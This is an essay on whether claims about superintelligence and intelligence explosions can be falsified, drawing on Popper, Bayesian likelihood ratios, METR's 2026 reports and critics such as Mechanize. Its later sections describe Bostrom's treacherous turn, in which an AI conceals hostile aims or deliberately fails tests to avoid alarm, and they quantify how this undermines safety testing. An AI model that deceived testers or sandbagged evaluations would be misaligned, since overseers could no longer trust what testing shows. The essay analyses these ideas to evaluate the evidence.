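# Falsifiability of the case for superintelligence and the evaluation of claims about unprecedented AI capability gains

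## What is being claimed when people say AI could become vastly more powerful than humans?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Some AI researchers, company leaders and forecasters expect one within a few years, usually through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. If that process becomes strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. Among other objections, critics say that no observation could ever show these expectations to be wrong. Whether this objection is fair depends on exactly what a given person expects.

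People use the word "superintelligence" in different senses. Some mean an AI that can do whatever a person at a computer can do, just as well. Anyone could check for such a system on a given day by asking whether human engineers and accountants still contribute anything besides taking responsibility for mistakes. It would change the economy enormously, even if it were no better at accounting than a good accountant. Others mean an AI far beyond the best humans, and this stronger sense has caused most of the argument.

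### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in *Irving John Good*, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

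The feedback step follows from that definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

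"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the definition guarantees a designer better than any human but not that each generation can improve on itself by as much as the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving but never gain more than 20 points in total. If the gains are instead 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, each a tenth larger than the last, the total grows without limit, and it grows faster and faster if the rounds take equal time. Good's feedback step is the same in both cases. The outcome depends on how hard the next improvement is compared with how much better the designer has become, which is an empirical question that the definition can't settle.

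B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary human ability would not be worth the money, but thought it "fairly probable" that "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. If he was right, a builder who reaches human-level intelligence is already close to ultraintelligence. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together. The writer Vernor Vinge took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and both men gave dates for when such machines might arrive.

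### Direction, speed and scale

Good's paper contains a definition, a mechanism, a date and a guess about the size of the leap, but people tend to accept or reject all of them together. The phrase "believing in superintelligence" encourages this because it combines several separate empirical questions and divides people into camps. It would be more useful to ask what one person expects to see that another does not.

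The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims. The first is that within a few years, AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, which will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale.

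Williams considers himself a sceptic, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the predicted changes, not their direction. According to these arguments, self-improvement may be slower than its advocates expect, superintelligence may be patchier and less powerful, and society may change more gradually. He knows of no decisive argument even about speed, so he concludes that sceptics have to accept that the people they doubt might be right.

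It is helpful to distinguish the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, because a claim about direction alone commits nobody to much. "AI will do more and more of AI research" would be true even if AI's share rose by one per cent a decade. Most of what alarms people, and most of what anyone could test, concerns speed and scale. That category includes separate claims about a date, a mechanism, the shape of the curve, and who is ahead.

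### Five claims

A finer division separates five claims.

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. Humans can build it by a stated date.
3. It will come through self-sustaining acceleration, that is, through an intelligence explosion.
4. The rise will be sudden.
5. One developer or system will pull far ahead of all others.

Claims 2 to 5 all presuppose claim 1, which doesn't depend on any of them. Those four claims are less closely connected to each other than they seem. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion without predicting when it will happen, or expect a sudden rise in capability from a single human discovery made without AI's help.

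Claim 1 is the most modest. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a critic of the argument, begins its list of the argument's premises with the observation that thinking minds exist. Brains are physical objects that think, so physics permits thinking matter. The further assumption is that the human brain is not the upper limit. Williams's kind of sceptic accepts at least the first half of this, since he rules out any appeal to mysterious mechanisms that machines could never copy. Some critics do not accept claim 1 at all. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to the essay *AI as a Normal Technology*, lists among the theses it opposes that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". That phrase combines two objections. One is that it is unclear what "greatly exceeds" could mean and on what scale. The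 other is a prediction about nature, that superintelligence is a meaningful idea but cannot exist.

Claim 2 adds a date, which makes it much easier to refute. Many dated forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project, the ratios were 111 and 114. Some of that gap may reflect which tasks staff choose to give the models, as well as what the models can do. If the whole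 gap is real, it counts against a forecast of 2027, much less against a forecast of 2060, and not at all against claim 1 alone. Similarly, the twentieth century ended without the machine that Good expected in it, which refuted his date but not the possibility of such a machine.

A report from late 2026 illustrates claim 3 unusually clearly, because one reader found it stronger evidence on one question than on another. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic with privileged access to the company. According to Williams's summary, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI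 research completely, a milestone on the way to most of the early dates that people give under claim 2, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

Davidson's reasoning rests on a feedback loop with three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. The middle link is doubtful because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour does not provide extra chips. Davidson thinks that a doubling of speed without any such shortage rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. It does not rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always found the most plausible version. If that happens, there will be no software intelligence explosion, meaning one that sustains itself while computing power and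 human staff stay fixed. Companies could still buy more chips and hire more people, and superintelligence could still arrive by a date someone has predicted. Claim 3 would then have failed in its purest form, but claims 1 and 2 would be unaffected.

Claim 4, that the rise will be sudden, is separate from the claim that progress will accelerate. Progress can accelerate for ten years with every step in public view. A sudden rise, in the sense that matters for evidence, involves a discontinuity, meaning a jump in a measured quantity far larger than its earlier trend predicted. The time horizon on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, as Williams reports, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. The first pace multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, and the second by about eleven. This large change of pace was spread over years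 of published results. If AI went on to pass the best humans at everything along a curve like that one, claim 4 would be false, but claims 1 to 3 could all be true. Good's remark about double the cost is an argument for claim 4 in particular, and a reader can reject his factor of two while still accepting his feedback step.

Claim 5 is about the distance between competitors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, treated it separately in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), under the heading "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions". In a local explosion, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, while in a distributed one, many developers accelerate together. If rivals matched every advance within a few months, nobody would pull far ahead, but the industry as a whole might still accelerate, even abruptly. Anthropic's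 redactions to the METR assessment are a small piece of evidence on this point. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore believes it has knowledge its rivals lack, which is what a lead consists of, but also that they could use that knowledge, which makes the lead fragile.

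### Falsifiability and the likelihood ratio

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Someone can test "The bus will come before nine" by waiting at the stop until nine, but however long they wait, they can't refute "A bus will come eventually". The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) used falsifiability to distinguish scientific theories from other kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of empty fields refutes "unicorns exist". Popper's favourite contrast was between Einstein and Freud. General relativity predicted exactly how far the sun shifts the apparent position of a star. The figure differed from Newton's, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the eclipse of 1919 could have shown it to be wrong. A Freudian could explain a man who drowns a child as a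 case of repression and a man who dives in to save one as a case of sublimation, so neither act could count against the theory.

Few observations refute anything outright, and for the rest the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it, with "odds" meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

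new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Doctors reason this way about tests. According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, about 2.5% of south Indians over 40 have the most common form of glaucoma, an eye disease, which gives odds of 1 to 39. If a test flags 90% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10% of people who do not, its likelihood ratio for a positive result is 90 divided by 10, or 9. A positive result therefore moves the odds to 9 to 39, a probability of about 19%. The patient is now far more likely to have glaucoma but still probably does not. A ratio of 1 means that the result was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the odds stay the same. A ratio of 0 means that the result was impossible if the claim is true, so the result falsifies the claim. Good, a pioneer of this style of statistics, called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence".

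### What AI can do in December 2026

Current AI systems are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. An AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Williams recounts that during 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and contributed to computer-checked proofs that settled two Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the original set, and results on these are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which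 summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential gains on some abilities and weaker results where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers scored them and found none useful. The models also did worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have made their fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward it, but nobody has a comparable way to check the choice of a new research direction.

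## Why is the claim so hard to refute by observation?

Of the five claims, only claim 2, that humans can build superintelligence by a stated date, has an obvious way to fail, which is for the date to pass without superintelligence. No number of disappointing years need refute the other four, or claim 2 if its defenders keep postponing the date. This is partly because of the claims' logical form and partly because of what people believe about AI: that many routes lead to superintelligence, that little happens before some threshold, that nobody can foresee what a cleverer agent would do, and that an AI might hide what it can do.

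### Claims without a date

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, gives an example of a statement that no observation could contradict: there exists a sequence of Latin verses that, if recited in the right manner at a certain time and place, makes the Devil appear, with "two small horns and one cloven hoof". Reciting the right verses successfully would prove the statement true, but a million failed attempts would not refute it, because the next sequence might be the right one, or the manner might have been wrong.

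Popper thought the statement was false, but not because of any observation. Some of his positivist friends, philosophers who wanted to tie meaning to experience, told him it was an ordinary empirical statement that happened to be false. He asked how they knew, and added that on their own theory of probability it was almost certainly true, since nearly anything exists somewhere in a large enough universe. He preferred to call it metaphysical, meaning untestable but not meaningless, and to reject it on other grounds.

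"AI will at some time greatly exceed the best humans" has the same form. One such AI would prove it, but a thousand years without one would not contradict it. Replacing "will" with "could" makes the statement even weaker, because something can be possible and never happen. "AI could become arbitrarily powerful" means that for every level of power, there is some possible AI that surpasses it. Banno (2020), in *Confirmable and influential metaphysics*, a forum discussion of the philosopher John Watkins, explains that nobody can verify or falsify a statement of the form "for every X, there is a Y". A machine that passes one level doesn't verify the claim, because there are always higher levels, and a machine that stalls doesn't falsify it, because a later one may do better.

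Observation therefore can't refute claim 1, that superintelligence is physically possible, or any undated version of claims 3 to 5, because of their logical form, but it can refute their denials. Popper's example is the perpetual motion machine. The statement that one exists is untestable, but the statement that none exists is a law of physics that a single working machine would refute. In the same way, "no machine will ever exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks" is falsifiable. By Popper's criterion, the sceptic who says this holds the scientific position and the believer holds the metaphysical one, but that doesn't settle which of them is right.

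A believer can make the claim testable by adding specific details. Popper contrasts "There exists a sea-serpent" with "There is a sea-serpent now on view in the British Museum", which anyone can check by going there. For superintelligence, the useful details are a date, a route and a measure. The versions below are illustrations, not anyone's forecasts.

| Version of the claim | What would contradict it |
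|---|---|
| AI will at some time greatly exceed the best humans. | Nothing |
| It will do so by the end of 2035. | No such AI by the end of 2035 |
| Once AI does all AI research without human help, progress will at least double in speed within two years. | Two years of fully automated research without a doubling |
| By the end of 2028, the longest time horizon on a named set of tasks will be at least 1,000 hours. | A longest horizon below 1,000 hours on that date |

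The version with a route starts from an event instead of a calendar date, so nobody can test it until AI does all the research. The version with a measure removes a different way to avoid refutation, since without one, people who agree on the date may still disagree about whether a given machine "greatly exceeds" anyone. Popper held that testability comes in degrees. A theory that predicts exactly how far a magnetic field splits the lines in an atom's spectrum is more testable than one that predicts only that the field affects the light.

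Evidence can make even an undated claim less probable without contradicting it. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, with every decade equally likely, and a 20% chance of never arriving. Her odds that it will arrive are 4 to 1. The probability of fifty years passing without it is 0.5 if it will arrive and 1 if it never will. If those years do pass without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and her odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second person also starts at 80% but spreads his expectation evenly over a thousand years. For him the ratio is 0.95, and he ends at 79%. The first person had to lower her estimate much more, although neither claim had a deadline in those fifty years. Much of the protection from refutation comes from vagueness about timing, which a believer can reduce by giving probabilities for different periods instead of a deadline.

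Popper held that existence statements are unfalsifiable only when they are isolated. If someone derives the claim about superintelligence from a theory of how ability grows with computing power, that theory makes predictions about next year's models that may turn out wrong. If they do, the argument for the claim fails, though the claim itself might still be true.

### Many routes to the same place

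In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes several ways in which machines could surpass people. Programmers might write an AI from scratch. Engineers might copy a human brain into a computer, or fail to copy it but learn enough from the attempt to build a hybrid. Some readers complain that this variety makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever a critic rules out one route, the theory's defenders can turn to another.

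Defenders reply that a list of routes is finite, so a critic can work through it and reject the conclusion if every route looks implausible. They add that nobody objects when safety engineers say an aeroplane can fail in many ways. Some concede that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive if it had made bold predictions about the following few years, but they say the same of almost every book.

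Used well, an argument from many possible routes to superintelligence is robust but still responds to evidence, because each route that is ruled out lowers the overall chance of success. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success by some date. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If critics show that two of the routes are dead ends, that chance falls to 49%. If they rule out four, it falls to 20%.

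It matters a great deal whether the routes are independent. All five might depend on one assumption, such as that people will have enough resources to reach ability well beyond the human level. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each route has a 20% chance of working given that it is, the chance that at least one works is 34% instead of 67%. Adding more routes cannot raise the total above 50%. A long list of routes that share a doubtful assumption therefore looks stronger than it is, and a critic does better to attack the assumption than the routes.

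Bostrom's five routes are separate ways that superintelligence could arise in future, not separate observations that support the claim. Defenders sometimes compare the routes to the evidence that the Earth is round, such as photographs from space, the Earth's shadow on the Moon and ships that sink below the horizon. The comparison is misleading because those are observations of a fact that already holds, and each would be surprising if the Earth were flat.

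Appealing to many possible routes to superintelligence becomes an evasion when the list is endless, or when believers add a new route only after an old one has failed and never become less confident. A reader can check whether the new route was on the list before the failure and whether the believers' confidence fell afterwards. Even when the appeal is legitimate, it protects only claims that don't specify a route, chiefly claims 1 and 2. Claim 3, that superintelligence will come through self-sustaining acceleration, depends on one route, so it fails if that route does.

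### Thresholds

According to a threshold claim, little visible happens until AI passes some level of ability, and then much happens fast. Someone who holds this view expects ordinary years before the threshold, as does someone who thinks every year will be ordinary. Another ordinary year therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is little evidence for either view over the other. This makes claim 4, that the rise will be sudden, and the sudden versions of claim 3 hard to refute by observation.

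The claim is hardest to refute when nobody says where the threshold lies. If AI passes some level of ability and no intelligence explosion follows, a believer can conclude that the threshold is higher. Banno gives the similar example of someone who believes that a military base holds a flying saucer. After investigators have searched every known base, the believer says that the saucer is in a secret one. A believer in thresholds can likewise suppose that a developer has built the decisive system but not released it.

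Some thresholds do give warning, though. Take again the rounds of self-improvement that illustrated Good's argument, and call the ratio of each gain to the previous one *r*. As long as *r* is below 1, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − *r*:

- at *r* = 0.5, 10 points become 20;
- at *r* = 0.8, they become 50;
- at *r* = 0.9, they become 100;
- at *r* = 0.99, they become 1,000.

The threshold is *r* = 1, where the amplification has no limit. If *r* rises gradually as AI gets better at research, people will see each human improvement amplified twofold, then fivefold, then tenfold before the explosion starts. Anyone who expects an explosion from a gradual rise in *r* therefore predicts that something unusual will happen first. The threshold would come without warning only if *r* jumped from well below 1 to above it in a single step, and anyone who claims there will be no warning needs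 a reason to expect that jump.

### Means that nobody can list

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers, who were among the first to feel the effect of the idea of superhuman machines, ran into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that some of that future must be unpredictable. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

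The proof concerns only complete and precise prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. It also depends on the doubtful assumption that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. A beginner can predict a chess program's next move by running a second copy of it, without understanding chess.

Still, the conclusion is roughly right for a person working without such a copy, and it makes claims about superintelligence hard to attack. Suppose a critic argues that AI cannot keep accelerating its own development because it will run short of chips for experiments, the bottleneck Davidson finds most plausible. A defender answers that a cleverer AI would find experiments that need fewer chips. If the critic shows that one such shortcut fails, the defender can reply that the AI would find another that no human has thought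 of. The critic can't win this exchange, because "there is a shortcut" has the same form as "there are verses that summon the Devil". The appeal to unknown means protects claim 3. It also protects claim 5, that one system will pull far ahead, when someone asks how that system would hold off its rivals.

This defence is weaker in domains that people understand well. Yampolskiy cites the argument that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists understand the rules of chemistry and where they come from. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often discovered surprising ways to influence one another. "It would find a way" is therefore a stronger reply about persuasion than about chemistry. Its strength as a reply about the shortage of chips depends on how well researchers understand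 why experiments need so much computing power.

A result can be predictable even when the actions that lead to it are not. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make on each turn, but they expected it to try to win, and it won. Their expectation was testable because the machine could have lost. Claims about superintelligence usually have the same two parts, that nobody can say how it would succeed and that it would succeed anyway. The record of games supports the second part for chess programs, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so the support has to come from somewhere else, such as the records of narrower systems or a theory of what greater intelligence can achieve.

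A defender who says that nothing about a superintelligence can be foreseen must also give up the prediction that it would win. Bostrom avoids this mistake. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, he doubts that the future beyond superintelligence is unpredictable and predicts, among other things, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggests that people could predict much of what such a future will contain by working out what the makers of the first superintelligence will value.

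### An AI that hides its aims or abilities

Developers could test whether a powerful AI is safe by keeping it in a closed simulation, known as a box, and testing it many times before release. Bostrom argues that this could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI with hostile aims and enough intelligence would realise that it would have to behave well to be released. It would cooperate until it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual", and only then pursue its own aims. Good behaviour from a weak AI would therefore be no evidence about how it would behave once strong.

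In this form, the argument concerns danger, which none of the five claims mentions. Bostrom also describes a variant that bears directly on them. The AI might hide its abilities as well as its aims, under-report its progress and "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests" to avoid causing alarm. If so, a low score is no evidence of low ability, and disappointing test results don't count against claims 3, 4 and 5. Claim 2 could even survive a missed date, because a superintelligence might already exist without anyone's knowledge.

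*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares the treacherous turn to an argument about God. Philosophers who reject God's existence often point to suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer that burns in a forest fire where nobody sees it. They argue that an all-powerful and perfectly good God would not allow pointless suffering, and that suffering that looks pointless probably is. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering looks pointless is no evidence that it is. Bostrom similarly rejects the inference that an AI is harmless because it seems harmless, since the AI may be able to outthink the people observing it.

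Critics of sceptical theism argue that the reasoning meant to protect belief in God also undermines ordinary moral judgement. If you found a child tied to a tree in a wood and bleeding to death, almost everyone would say that you should help. But if you have no idea which suffering serves a greater good, then for all you know, rescuing the child would prevent a greater good.

Danaher sees a narrower problem with the treacherous turn, which threatens what people learn about AI by observing it but leaves most beliefs about the world alone. If an AI can hide its abilities well enough, one that has crossed the threshold may already exist. Danaher's examples from 2015 are Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson, which might have been hiding their abilities until later. Developers learn about their machines by testing them, and this suspicion would make the test results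 worthless.

Danaher sees two ways to respond and does not choose between them. One is to treat the consequence as absurd and give up or revise the idea that led to it. On this view, Bostrom has revived David Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises are any reason to expect another, and has applied it only to AI. People rightly ignore Hume's doubt in daily life, so they should go on trusting careful tests. The other response is to accept the consequence. If humans cannot judge what a superintelligence might do, then Bostrom is not worried enough, and people should stop all AI research at once. Danaher anticipates the objection that this would throw away great benefits. He replies that, on Bostrom's reasoning, an AI that brings benefits in the short term might still be harmful in the long term, and nobody could tell.

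The comparison with Hume is the weaker part of his case. Hume's doubt applies equally to every regularity, including the sunrise, which we have no particular reason to doubt. Bostrom gives a specific reason to distrust an AI's good behavior, which is that the AI may have both a motive to deceive and the ability to do it. People already discount evidence on those grounds. An employer, for example, gives less weight to how an applicant behaves in an interview than to how he behaved when he thought nobody was watching.

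Likelihood ratios show how much to discount a passed safety test. Suppose a friendly AI passes 99% of the time, and a hostile AI that cannot recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then favours friendliness by 99 to 20, a ratio of about 5. If a hostile AI has a 10% chance of being able to recognise the test and fake a pass as reliably as a friendly one, hostile AIs pass about 28% of the time overall, and the ratio falls to 3.5. If that chance is 90%, they pass 91% of the time and the ratio is 1.09, so the test is nearly useless. With these invented figures, the treacherous turn weakens the evidence more the likelier it is that the AI can deceive, but makes it nearly worthless only when that ability is close to certain. Danaher's paralysing suspicion would be justified at 90% but not at 10%.

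The likelihood of concealment depends partly on claim 4. Before an AI can hide an ability, it has to understand that it is being tested and see an advantage in hiding it. Bostrom calls this stage the conception of deception and concedes that observers may briefly have a chance to catch it, though he thinks the AI might quickly cover its tracks. If abilities grow gradually, testers should see clumsy attempts at deception before skilled ones, which would warn them. There may be no clumsy stage if abilities jump. Someone who uses hidden ability to explain why no sudden rise is visible is therefore relying on the claim in dispute.

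Detectives face a similar difficulty. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that a culprit may plant fingerprints to frame an innocent person, so an investigator should not drop a suspicion the first time a search for evidence fails. A reasonable investigator does drop it eventually, though there is no exact point at which to do so. Conspiracy theorists never drop theirs, because on their theory a successful conspiracy would produce a lack of evidence.

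### Untestable claims and evasive defenders

Drawing on a paper Boudry wrote with Johan Braeckman, *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), a philosophical study of pseudoscience, distinguishes two ways a belief system can withstand contrary evidence. An "epistemic defense mechanism" is part of the system's own structure, while an "immunizing strategy" is something defenders bring in from outside to rescue the system when such evidence arrives.

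Freud's treatment of his critics is an example of a built-in defence. He held that people rejected psychoanalysis because of their own repressed wishes, which is how they would behave if his model of the mind was right. The Jehovah's Witnesses provide an example of rescue from outside. After their prediction that Christ would return in 1873–74 failed, they argued that he had returned as an invisible spirit.

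The claim is hard to test because it involves thresholds crossed without warning, unknown means and hidden abilities. These features don't show that anyone is being dishonest, since we would expect any machines far cleverer than people to use methods that are hard to foresee and deceptions that are hard to detect.

A defender can also avoid refutation by postponing the date after each failed prediction, or by retreating from a strong claim to a weak one. Boudry calls this retreat the "Motte and Bailey Doctrine", a term from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, who named it after a kind of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant open land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a safe stone tower where nobody wants to live. The five claims make such a retreat easy. For example, someone might predict an intelligence explosion within three years, which combines claims 2 and 3. When questioned,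 they fall back on claim 1, that nothing in physics forbids superintelligence. Once the critics have gone, they return to the three-year prediction when advising governments.

Sceptics can also rescue their claim by revising it when it fails, even though the claim itself is falsifiable. For example, a sceptic might say that no machine will ever manage some task, then decide after a machine manages it that the task never required intelligence.

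Some patches are legitimate. Boudry follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who observed that scientists in every field surround their central ideas with auxiliary assumptions and adjust these when a prediction fails. An adjustment is respectable if it leads to new predictions, and suspect if it only protects the central idea. Suppose a forecaster misses her date and blames a shortage of chips. She gives her critics a new way to prove her wrong if she adds that progress will speed up by a stated amount once supply improves, but not if she merely moves the date.

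The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum insisted that critics distinguish a theory from the stubbornness of its defenders. Boudry agrees where this is possible, but he points out that nobody can say with authority where a theory ends and the excuses begin, and that an excuse can become part of the theory. Some parapsychologists explained failed experiments by saying that psychic powers are elusive, and elusiveness arguably became part of their theory. The same claim can also be part of one person's theory and an excuse for someone else. In 2014, Bostrom described AIs that hide their abilities, as part of his account of what such machines would be like. A forecaster who first mentions hidden abilities the year after her deadline passed is using them as an excuse, as the Witnesses used the invisible spirit.

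## Is a claim less credible because it is hard to refute?

A claim can be hard to refute even when its proponents are honest and don't postpone their predicted dates. Some critics think being hard to refute is reason enough to reject warnings about superintelligence, or at least to keep them out of lawmaking.

### The charge

The investor Marc Andreessen raised the objection in June 2023, in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He was answering people who wanted extreme restrictions on AI because nobody could rule out a future catastrophe. He called their position unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that danger was getting close. He complained that the main answer was that he couldn't prove a catastrophe wouldn't happen.

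He was referring to the hypothesis that AI will decide to kill people. He considers this a category error because, in his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He is much less sceptical about how powerful AI will become. In the same essay, he calls AI quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created, and says it may cause the greatest economic boom of all time. That forecast fails his own test, because "may" is compatible with no boom.

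In November 2025, the AI company Mechanize published a fuller version of the charge, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they do demand a theory with evidence behind it. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's preferences should have consequences for existing AIs, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent ones.

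Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real aims, because its makers trained it until it behaved that way, and many different aims could lead an AI to play a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody. Both explanations fit, but the second is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining events only after they happen, and compare their method to theology. A decade earlier, Danaher had made a narrower comparison to theology, about the treacherous turn.

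The commenter S.K. answered the Mechanize essay point by point. The most useful reply is that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, peaceful behaviour today is about equally likely whether or not AIs have hostile aims, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But then today's peaceful behaviour doesn't support believers either, so they need some other reason to think AIs will turn hostile. The cookie example works because people have met thousands of colleagues and almost none were poisoners, but nobody has a comparable record for machines that could get away with harming people.

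### From what AIs want to what they can do

This dispute is mainly about what AIs will want, which is not part of any of the five claims. Ability is easier to test than motive. The colleague's cookies are much better evidence of his baking than of his intentions. Similarly, an AI that finds a new proof has shown that it can find proofs, whatever its aims. Only failure is ambiguous, because an AI might fail on purpose.

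Two parts of the Mechanize argument do apply to the question of power. The first is the demand for predictions about the period before superintelligence. Someone who makes claim 2, about a date, or claim 3, about self-sustaining acceleration, can usually say what should happen to benchmark scores or time horizons along the way, but someone who makes a threshold claim that allows no warning can't.

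The other part directly disputes claim 4, that the rise will be sudden. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division, because most technologies develop incrementally. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them.

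This is a reason to give claim 4 a low initial probability, but it does not test the claim. How low that probability should be depends on how much AI resembles other technologies. Few other technologies could help design their own successors, and people who expect a sudden rise base their argument on this feature. The argument also does not count against claim 3, because AI could pass through every intermediate stage while its progress kept accelerating.

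Some critics attack the idea of powerful AI itself. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), calls true AI "utterly implausible". He compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building, where a visitor might panic about monsters or might turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. The comparison is a fair warning against panic, but it assumes that there is a light switch. People can inspect a room that already exists, but much of AI's future depends on what they build. If the visitor can't find a switch, concluding that the room is empty is no more justified than concluding that it is full of monsters.

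Another objection comes from Fearon, who asks how anyone could define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That reply shows only that failing to imagine something is poor evidence against it. A better answer is to define superintelligence by what it does. Doctors could recognise smallpox by its symptoms long before anyone knew about viruses, and people could likewise recognise an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything without understanding how it works.

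Critics also question motives, though they disagree about whose interests the belief serves. Andreessen points out that some people earn a living by warning about AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of existential risk mainly distracts people from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Either account might explain why the belief is popular. But a belief can be both profitable and true, so these motives are a reason to check the evidence and don't show whether the belief is true. El Louadi's complaint that AI companies' revenues lag behind their investments is more relevant, since weak sales would be some evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do most valuable work.

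### Who has to prove what

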